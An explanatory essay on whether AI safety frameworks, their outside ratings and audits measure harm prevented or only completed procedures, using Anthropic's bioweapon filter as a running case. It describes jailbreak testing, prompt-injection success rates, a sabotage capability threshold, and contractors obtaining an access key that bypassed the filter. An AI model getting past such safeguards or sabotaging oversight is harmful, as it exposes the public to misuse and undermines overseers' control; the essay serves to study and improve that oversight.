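# Do AI Safety Frameworks Measure Harm or Completed Procedures?

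## What is in an AI safety framework, and what would count as a result?

An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed late that year. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of the promises in these frameworks began as voluntary. Legislators have since drawn on them for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

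AI safety frameworks produce plenty of evidence that companies run tests, publish reports and install filters. That evidence does not by itself show whether anyone is safer as a result. To find out, it helps to know first what the companies have promised.

### The parts of a framework

Anthropic's policy is a good example because it has gone through nine versions, and the changes show which earlier promises Anthropic found unworkable. The current text, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. It covers only catastrophic risk, by which Anthropic means harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Other policies deal with everyday misuse.

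Within that scope Anthropic sets four capability thresholds, each a description of what a model would have to be able to do before stronger precautions become necessary:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
- A model has enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that it could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences.
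- Models can replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, the company runs evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Since October 2024 Anthropic has not fixed these tests in advance. Its staff must instead argue from the available evidence, and the company publishes that argument in a Risk Report every three to six months, with an estimate of the risk remaining after safeguards. For the first threshold, the safeguards include conversation filters, access controls for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model.

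The rule for release has changed most. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every relevant competitor can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic has yet to match them. Otherwise the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the company must explain why the benefits justify the risks.

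An outsider could in principle have tested the old rule by checking whether the model crossed the line, whether the safeguards were ready, and whether work stopped. Under the new rule, an outsider can confirm that Anthropic published an argument but has to judge its quality. The policy also provides for a third party to review "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" roughly once a year.

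OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is similarly built around "Tracked Categories" of capability that could lead to severe harm. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a companion document explaining how its practices correspond to the Californian and European rules.

### From work done to harm avoided

People who evaluate public programmes commonly describe them as a chain. Resources support activities, activities produce outputs, and outputs are supposed to lead to outcomes and, in the long run, some wider impact. Speed cameras are a clear example.

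| Link | Speed cameras | AI safety framework | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Money, technicians | Staff, computing power | Spending |
| Activities | Choosing sites, fitting cameras | Running tests, building filters | Effort |
| Outputs | Cameras in place | Reports published, tests finished, filters installed | Output measure |
| Performance | Drivers slow down | Models refuse dangerous requests, filters catch them | Behaviour measure |
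| Outcomes | Fewer injuries on that road | Fewer attacks, thefts or injuries | Outcome measure |
| Long-run impact | Safer travel nationally | Lower risk of catastrophe across the industry | Outcome measure over a longer period |

The performance row is an addition. Many evaluators would count performance as an early outcome, but it needs a separate row for AI because a filter can work faultlessly while the people it blocks get what they want elsewhere.

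Here, "output" means completed work. Engineers also use the word for whatever a model writes or does, as when a filter "checks outputs", but we call that a model response. An output measure counts or checks completed work. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had achieved a safety goal by completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. The report may well lead to better safeguards, but the goal only required completing it.

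An output measure, such as whether evaluations finished on time, can record a failure when the work actually improved. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that the delay had made them better.

The word "outcome" is also ambiguous. In 2024 Anthropic called its revised safeguard requirements "more outcome-focused", meaning that they specified the standard a defence must reach and left the choice of controls open. In the table's terms, that standard concerns behaviour, while an outcome measure records what happens to people, property or institutions.

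Four more terms describe how harm comes about. A hazard is anything that could cause damage, such as an icy bend in a road or a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Exposure is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, such as the number of cars that take the bend or conversations in which someone could ask the model how. It is the denominator in a harm rate, as miles are in injuries per million miles. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, like a car skidding and stopping short of the barrier. Realised harm is damage that has occurred.

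### One filter, followed along the chain

Anthropic's filter against biological misuse uses classifiers, which are smaller AI models that read a user's request and the main model's response as it appears, and can block the exchange. In October 2024, the company described this design as one of four layers of protection. The other three were access controls, slower monitoring after the fact, and rapid repairs when someone gets around the safeguards. Anthropic first released models with the filter in May 2025.

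That release shows that the first step, adoption, has happened. Adoption would imply a good test result only if the classifiers recognised dangerous requests, including cleverly disguised ones, and installing them is no evidence that they do.

The evidence comes from testing. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal the company set in February 2026, which was to build an in-house method for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting past the filter) that matched the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. In October Anthropic reported that it had succeeded. An automated attacker was tested on eight questions against three generations of classifier. It beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 pairings and equalled it in the other. It took one to two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

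This is good news about the test but less clearly so about the filter, because the comparison ranks attackers against each other and does not show what share of dangerous requests the filter stops. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) examined a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model specially designed instructions. It found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time, though that figure does not transfer directly to a biological filter.

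If the filter passes its tests, we can expect it to work in use only if it is switched on, real attackers are no better than the testers and ask for similar things, and the defence keeps pace with new methods of attack. Anthropic warned in its report on these safeguards that their effectiveness may shift as attackers and defenders adapt.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws the details from the company's August 2026 risk report. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A software flag intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. In its February 2026 risk report, published while the classifiers were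 off, Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. During this period, an output measure would have shown that the company had adopted a filter, and no laboratory test of the classifiers could have revealed that they were not running on these platforms.

Anthropic then reviewed the transcripts by having Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations contained material that could be used for good or harm.

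The exposure was therefore very large, but as far as anyone can tell it caused no harm. Whether it was a near miss depends on what the models could have helped someone do. Anthropic has said that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, though Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* also reports that the company can no longer give that assurance for its current models. A second failure on the same platforms is a clearer example of a near miss. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which for about two weeks could be used to reach models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no biological classifier blocking requests.

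The last step, from a filter that works in use to an attack prevented, asks the most. When the filter blocks someone, it prevents an attack only if:

- that person meant harm;
- they had the skill and materials to go through with it;
- they needed the model's help, and could not get it from another model, a colleague or a library;
- they did not come back under another name.

All of these concern what would have happened without the filter, and a company sees little of that. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning features in 30 days of activity, but could not be certain whether the researchers intended harm. In one case, the company blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible, work that could also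 contribute to a vaccine. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model*, citing NBC News, adds that the company found no concrete instance of a scientist with nefarious aims and closed the accounts out of caution. That may have been the right decision, but it does not show how many attacks were prevented.

A surveillance case shows how much the last two steps can differ. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a customer who used Claude to build a system that monitors some 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account but acknowledges that the ban did not affect the deployment of the finished system, which runs on local models.

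The contractor episode also weakens the most obvious outcome measure, the absence of any known attack. Anthropic found no attack in the conversations where the filter was off, which is the same result one would hope for where it was on. The absence of attacks therefore cannot be used by itself to distinguish a working filter from a missing one. The filter could still be useful, because most of the unfiltered conversations were short and an attacker would have had to know about the gap to target it, though the company concedes that such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

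Even if a framework were proven to work at one company, its long-run impact would remain uncertain. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause on the grounds that overall risk depends on every developer, and that those with the weakest protections could set the pace of development. An attacker whom Claude refuses to help may also get help from another model.

### Why there is so little harm to count

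Some of this uncertainty follows from what frameworks are for. They exist to stop rare disasters before the first one, so the events that trigger action under them are test results and forecasts. Bengio and colleagues describe how three leading developers strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. Nobody had to be hurt first. A policy that waited for casualties would supply better statistics and would have failed at its purpose. (How to estimate the frequency of something that has never happened is a statistical problem in its own right.)

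In November 2026, Anthropic extended the same logic by declaring that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research "based on what we expect from future models", according to a securities filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Zinner argues that waiting for measurements can make a safety decision lag behind the research it is meant to govern. But relying on expectations gives outsiders less to check. Judgements can differ even when there is past data. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

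Developers can also change a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons used to refer to models that "significantly help" dangerous actors, but since May 2026 it has referred to models that can substitute for scarce experts. The company says the new threshold better matches the danger it has in mind. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may give relevant actors significant help and still fall short of the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects that any leading developer whose model technically crosses a threshold will find a way around it if the crossing looks harmless. That is a prediction about motives, and Anthropic's explanation may be sincere, but staying below a threshold is weak evidence of safety over time if the developer can change it.

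Purpose explains only some of the missing data, because some AI harms are neither rare nor hypothetical. Anthropic describes criminals who used Claude to take more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Such thefts have countable victims and losses, yet none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cyberattacks, which thezvi finds odd. OpenAI does track cyber capability. In August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a critical level in its forthcoming Astra model, but it based that conclusion on internal tests and expert judgement, not on a count of break-ins.

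## What do ratings of safety frameworks count?

Companies write their own safety frameworks, and outside groups grade them using percentages or letter grades and rank them from best to worst. Most of the marks are for what a company has written down or arranged. Tests of how models behave count for less, and records of people coming to harm count for very little, so the results don't rank companies by how dangerous they are.

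### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), rates each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The researchers call the criteria an aspirational benchmark, which current industry practice does not reach.

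The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

| Dimension | What the company has to describe | Range of scores | Median | Best of all peers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, a search for unknown ones, and how each could lead to harm | 7–32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts, and which test results call for stronger safeguards | 5–28% | 17% | 39% |
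| Risk treatment | Its security and safeguards, and how it checks that they keep working | 5–41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object and who audits | 7–49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 8–34% | 18% | 54% |

A researcher gave each criterion a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), quoted the passage it was based on and suggested improvements. Two colleagues then checked the scores for consistency. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than loose wording such as "we may consider".

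Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, though SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Cohere came last with 8%.

The 54% in the bottom row is the score of a hypothetical company that matches the best of the twelve on every criterion. Stelling and colleagues calculated it by combining the best scores using the same weights. Such a company would score three times the median using only practices its peers already have. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow risk committees and internal auditors from banking or aviation. In risk analysis, the combined best score is only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods.

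This result is a useful answer to any company that calls stronger commitments impractical, but it is a ceiling only on written commitments, which take little effort to make. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

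The top score is also out of date. The team scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the February 2026 rewrite came too late to be included.

### What earns the marks

The team scored the text of the frameworks alone. They left out research papers, internal practice and model cards, which are the documents developers publish about a particular model's abilities and tests. Strictly speaking, then, all 65 criteria are output measures, because a company earns the marks by publishing a document with the right contents. But the contents differ in what they are about. Some passages describe procedures, some describe how safeguards should perform, and a few describe harm to people. Sorting a sample by subject gives this:

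| What the framework should contain | Subject | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| A schedule for repeating capability tests | Output | 100% (Anthropic) |
| Reviews by external auditors | Output | 90% (G42) |
| An executive in charge of the risk process | Output | 75% (Anthropic) |
| A method for checking that safeguards still work | Behaviour | 50% (four companies) |
| A numerical target for safeguards against misuse | Behaviour | 10% (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
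| A description of the harm the company will not accept | Outcome | 75% (Meta) |
| Monitoring of danger in the outside world, such as successful cyberattacks that use AI | Outcome | 50% (Google DeepMind) |
| Acceptable risk as a number, combining probability and severity | Outcome | 0% (nobody) |

Companies score well on procedural arrangements and badly on numbers that someone could later check. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. In one exception to this pattern, all twelve companies scored zero on a purely procedural commitment to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

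Even the criteria about behaviour and outcomes apply only to what a company promises, not to whether it keeps the promise. If a company wrote that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round its safeguards would succeed, it would gain marks for publishing that claim and keep them even if testers later got through 40% of the time.

The weights matter too. The criteria sit inside groups and subgroups, so the value of one criterion is the product of the weights above it. For a numerical target for misuse safeguards, that is

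0.50 × 0.35 × 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0085,

or about 0.85% of the total. A strong "tone from the top", meaning language that makes clear the company's commitment to managing risk, is worth almost exactly the same, about 0.83%. The promise not to interfere with outside evaluators is worth less than 0.2%, so universal failure on it barely shows in the totals. These weights reflect the researchers' judgement of what matters for risk management. They had no data on how much harm each practice prevents, and it is hard to see where such data would have come from.

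Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether commitments are present and cannot detect whether the processes are any good. A company could define a threshold clearly but set it too high to catch a dangerous model, or commit to an audit and then hire an auditor without the expertise to do it. A company with careful internal practice and a thin public document would score too low. They suggest that moving from the median score to 54% could make a substantial difference to safety, but only "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". They do not test that assumption.

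### A broader report card

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, only one of which is safety frameworks. The others are risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided which mattered most. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averaged the domains, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

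| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

Most of the 37 indicators are still output measures. A company can earn credit for publishing a whistleblowing policy, paying outsiders to find weaknesses, or disclosing the standing instructions it gives its model. Half of the ten information-sharing indicators concern voluntary cooperation, such as signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One of them is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, which five of the nine companies did.

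The risk assessment domain comes closer to practice because it looks at the tests that companies ran on their flagship models. This lets the index identify gaps in the evidence. The reviewers found, for instance, that no company had tested those models with a human uplift trial, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without AI. But if a rating records that a company ran a test without considering the result, it still only counts a completed procedure.

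The institute describes the "Current harms" domain as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". But four of the domain's nine indicators are benchmarks or sets of benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or stays honest under pressure. Others concern watermarks, privacy and whether a company protects its safeguards from customers who retrain the model. Only one of all 37 indicators, on major safety incidents, is mainly a record of harm caused by AI, and it also covers near misses and the company's response.

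The institute added that indicator in this edition, and incidents affected the grades. xAI failed the domain after reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. Reviewers also cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, and lawsuits alleging that chatbots from OpenAI and from Character.ai, a company the reviewers linked to Google DeepMind, had contributed to deaths and self-harm. Reading the companies' frameworks could not have revealed all this. But the reviewers weighed the cases by judgement and did not convert them into a rate, and a company with more users will tend to have more incidents even if its model is no more dangerous. Lawsuits are also not proof of harm. The institute concedes that relying on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the scope of harm.

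Different rubrics can also rank the same companies in a different order. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework sets out its threat scenarios and monitoring more explicitly, while the institute's panel put Google DeepMind well ahead. The two groups differed more sharply on xAI. Stelling and colleagues gave its framework 58% for risk culture, second only to Anthropic's, because of its passages on employee surveys and whistleblower protection, but the institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. xAI may have changed in the months between the two assessments, but its framework could also have described a culture that the company lacked.

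### Promises kept and promises withdrawn

A more direct approach is to check whether companies kept their promises. This is easy to do for the Seoul summit, where companies agreed to publish a framework. The twelve in SaferAI's study did so. Six others had not when the team made its assessment, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and the institute found that those two still had none in 2026.

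A company keeps a promise to share evaluation results by publishing a document, but the promise doesn't guarantee that it will. xAI's framework made this promise, yet, as Stelling and colleagues note, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Outsiders could spot this clear breach because the commitment was specific and the document's absence was public. A failure to run a test properly, or to fix what it revealed, would be much harder to see.

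Counting kept promises also leaves a loophole, because a company could keep a perfect record by weakening or withdrawing a pledge before it has to act on it. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

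SaferAI's team closely compared versions of two frameworks and found commitments that had become weaker or less specific. Google DeepMind first wrote that its safety case, the structured argument that a model is acceptably safe, "will be updated" through further testing, but later wrote that it would be updated "if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with a reference to an appropriate governance function. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The score fell in each case. The companies may have had good reasons and may not have changed what they do internally, but they gave no clear justification, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it had weakened its own commitments.

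Letter grades are less precise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, gave Anthropic a C+ for its safety framework and an overall score of 2.67. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. In July 2026 its overall score was 2.66 and its framework grade had risen to a B-, even though one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel liked the new policy's detail and its provision for outside reviews. The panel had also gained a member, so a small rise may mean little. Still, the grades alone did not show the most important change in Anthropic's promises.

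### Do better marks go with less harm?

Some critics think this kind of paperwork has little to do with safety. Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) reviewed 130 empirical studies of AI governance in *The Moral Check* and describe traditional oversight as combining "high procedural maturity" with "alarming scientific immaturity". They write that checklists and voluntary charters cannot empirically verify anything, and they cite research in which formal codes of ethics changed decisions only when organisations enforced them.

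That is a reasonable warning about what a checklist can prove, but it does not mean that paperwork and safety have a correlation near zero. Calculating that correlation would require a score for procedures and a comparable rate of harm for each of many companies. A large collection of studies, on topics from the technical durability of safeguards to the psychology of developers, does not necessarily supply those pairs.

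The institute's index is a rough substitute. With the letter grades in the table above converted to points, the correlation between the safety framework and current harms grades is about 0.7. This is weak evidence because there are only nine companies, reviewers who admire a company's policy may be generous about its products, and the harms grade rests heavily on benchmarks. There are also large exceptions. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework and got a C- for current harms, while Meta and xAI have one and got a D- and an F. So these grades neither confirm the critics' suspicion nor show that a better framework makes a company safer.

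Amin and colleagues propose a scheme in which breaching a critical safety condition halts a release, whatever the company's other marks. This would fix at least one weakness of averages. Under SaferAI's weights, a detailed account of a company's committees can make up for the lack of any numerical safeguard target. How well a hard stop works depends on the condition chosen, however, and someone still has to show that meeting that condition prevents harm.

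### Why raters want specific promises anyway

Raters accused of grading paperwork can reply, with good reason, that outsiders cannot hold a company to a promise too vague to break. If a framework states how much risk the company will accept, regulators, investors and the public can see when a decision departs from that limit or a later version relaxes it. Stelling and colleagues point out that the law increasingly depends on this kind of precision. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though what would count as a violation remains unclear. A court would have little basis for finding that a company had violated a policy made up of phrases like "as appropriate".

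The same law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since firm commitments create legal exposure. SaferAI's researchers accept this and say that the exposure is part of what frameworks are for. GovAI, writing about Anthropic's rewrite, gives more weight to companies being honest about their constraints than to their keeping commitments they won't follow. Both points are sound. An abandoned promise left in a framework would score well and mislead everyone who relied on it. An honest statement that the company will use its judgement avoids misleading people but leaves outsiders with little to check.

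Stelling and colleagues think the disagreement depends on what a framework is for. Loose wording may be sensible if the framework is meant to help a company learn how to manage unfamiliar risks, but it defeats the purpose if the framework is meant to let outsiders hold the company to account. They judge that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn. They also allow that accountability could come from an independent auditor with enough access to verify what a company does, even if its public commitments are vague.

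## What can an audit of a safety framework establish?

An auditor can examine a company's operations, or at least its files, to check whether staff did what the framework promised, while a rater sees only what the company has chosen to publish. An audit can therefore establish facts that a rater can't, such as whether a test took place before a model's release and who approved the result. But in most audits, including the only one that a US state has so far made compulsory for AI developers, auditors check only whether the company followed its own framework, so they consider harm only where the framework mentions it.

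### Turning a promise into something checkable

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The paper uses "review" for checks that a company volunteers for and "audit" for more formal ones, which are usually required by law. Both involve much the same steps.

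The work starts with the wording, because few sentences in a framework are checkable as they stand. Suppose a company promises that its safety case will remain accurate after a model's release. Nobody can look that up. So the company, or a firm it hires, breaks the promise into controls, which are specific practices that either exist or don't. In the mock example that Homewood and colleagues give, this promise becomes five controls:

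- Two named people monitor the safety case.
- The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
- Staff review the threats every quarter.
- Staff meet to check the safety case after each release.

The auditor marks each of the five controls yes or no. This is much easier than auditing the original promise, which was about whether an argument is true. But the controls are output measures that cover meetings, protocols and job assignments, so all five could be in place even if the safety case is wrong.

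A company can also grade its processes on a maturity scale. Homewood and colleagues illustrate this with a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. At the lowest of five levels, the company does little or no forecasting. At the highest, its forecasts are consistently as accurate as those of the best forecasters, and a reviewer can recalculate the scores. Accuracy is a test of performance, but companies often aim for the third level, which only requires them to make forecasts consistently and use them in decisions. They don't have to track whether the forecasts were right until the fourth level.

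Next the auditor gathers evidence. Organisation charts and board minutes show who is supposed to be responsible. Internal reports and approval emails show whether a process ran. The auditor learns how people do the work in practice by interviewing staff or watching them carry out a task from start to finish. System logs, test results and the auditor's own experiments show what the technology does. Each type of evidence costs more to gather than the one before and exposes more secrets, so a company has reasons to stop early.

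What an audit can establish depends heavily on how much the auditor gets to examine. An organisation chart would not have revealed that the bioweapon filter was off on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Logging was off too, so an auditor would have had to notice that records were missing, which is harder than finding a fault in existing records.

Interviews can fill such gaps. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. But employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, expect nothing to change, or hold shares that would lose value if a release were delayed.

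The auditor then tests a random selection of controls and records any deviations. Random selection is fair, but even an honest audit can easily miss a rare lapse in an important control. If staff skipped a required approval one time in 25, an auditor who checked 30 cases at random would find nothing wrong about 29% of the time (0.96³⁰ ≈ 0.29).

Under a voluntary scheme, the company decides how much of an audit's result to disclose. It can publish the detailed findings, publish a summary, announce only that a review took place, or keep everything private. In nuclear power, for example, the World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps its reviews of power plants confidential, though a plant may disclose that it had one. Confidentiality can make staff more candid, but outsiders then learn at most that a review was completed.

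### Following a framework that is too weak

A company can pass a compliance review, which checks whether it did what its safety framework says, and still fail an adequacy review, which checks whether following the framework would keep risk acceptably low.

Suppose a developer's safety framework says that staff will send 500 dangerous requests to the biological filter every quarter, and that the company will not release a model unless the filter blocks at least 95% of them. An auditor inspects the records and finds that the company complied in full. Staff ran the tests on time, the filter blocked 96% of the requests, and the right executive signed the form before release.

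Now a second reviewer examines the commitment itself. Nothing in the framework limits how often one person may try. If the filter blocks each attempt with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, someone who tries 20 times will get through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Nearly two thirds of people who tried that many times would succeed. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal would probably do better. The reviewer might also find that all 500 requests were in plain English, with none of the disguises attackers use. The company has kept a promise that provides little protection.

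Compliance reviews are more common partly because they are easier. They don't require agreement about how much risk is acceptable, and the company has already written the standard they check against. The outside review in Anthropic's policy is of this kind, as its wording about procedural compliance shows.

A review that METR (2026) published in May 2026 comes closer to assessing adequacy. It covers the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on catastrophic risk from models automating research and development. METR judged Anthropic's argument rather than just confirming that there was one. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix on how it conducted the review. Such reviews are still unusual. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found little outside investment in checking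 whether safeguards are sufficient against a clearly defined threat.

Even a good adequacy review is a forecast. The reviewer in the invented example can predict that people will get past the filter, but would have to look outside the company to learn whether anyone did and how they used the answer.

### How sure can an auditor be?

Two auditors can reach the same verdict on very different grounds, so Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. The levels rank how much confidence an audit deserves, whatever standard the auditor applies, so a high level doesn't mean the company did well.

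| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor can see | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One system, mostly through its programming interface, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; systems the company doesn't mention |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems in more depth, decision records, past incidents, staff from different departments | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment |
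| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Every model's inner workings, and any process or decision the auditor asks about | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely relies on the company's account of how things work. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is useful, but it quickly becomes outdated and applies only to the system tested.

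An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, and could report having repeated the company's own capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. The auditor should catch negligence and cherry-picked results, as long as the sampled parts of the company resemble the rest. An AAL-3 auditor could rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, and an AAL-4 auditor could confirm that the company had kept to agreed limits even if it was actively trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues have in mind something like arms treaty verification. When they wrote, they thought only AAL-1 was immediately achievable and expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take until 2027 at the earliest, and only with heavy investment.

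The main reason to want the higher levels is that an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who examines a company's best-known product and misses a riskier system elsewhere. The contractor platforms fit this example. An AAL-1 audit of the public version of Claude in late 2025 could have correctly found that the biological filter was switched on and working, but it would not have covered the contractors' conversations. An AAL-2 audit might have caught the problem, but only if the auditor had thought to sample those platforms. Under AAL-3, every company activity is in scope unless someone gives a reason to exclude it, so the auditor would have had a much better chance of catching the problem.

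A higher assurance level makes an auditor more confident in a conclusion but doesn't change what the conclusion is about. The example conclusions that Brundage and colleagues give for the four levels cover what a model can do, whether staff followed a procedure, and whether the company kept within agreed limits, but not whether anyone was hurt. An auditor at AAL-4 could therefore be almost certain that staff followed a procedure and still not know whether anyone was hurt.

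The proposal also comes from people who would benefit from more demand for audits. Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes AI auditing, and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed too. Those three organizations evaluate AI models and have since taken up work inside OpenAI. The contributors also know the practical obstacles to auditing better than most.

### What Illinois will require from 2028

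Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and New York have similar laws that don't require an audit. New York's legislators originally passed an audit requirement, but according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), negotiators removed it after heavy industry lobbying.

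The auditor must judge "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act. That section requires a developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It also covers the reports that must accompany new models, regular summaries of risk from models used inside the company, and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor's report has to contain:

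- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods used, and the lead auditor's signature.

The Act requires a framework to describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before release. An auditor would therefore check that the company carried out such a review, but would not have to agree with its conclusions. The auditor also does not have to decide whether the framework is any good, count injuries, thefts or attacks, or estimate how many the framework prevented.

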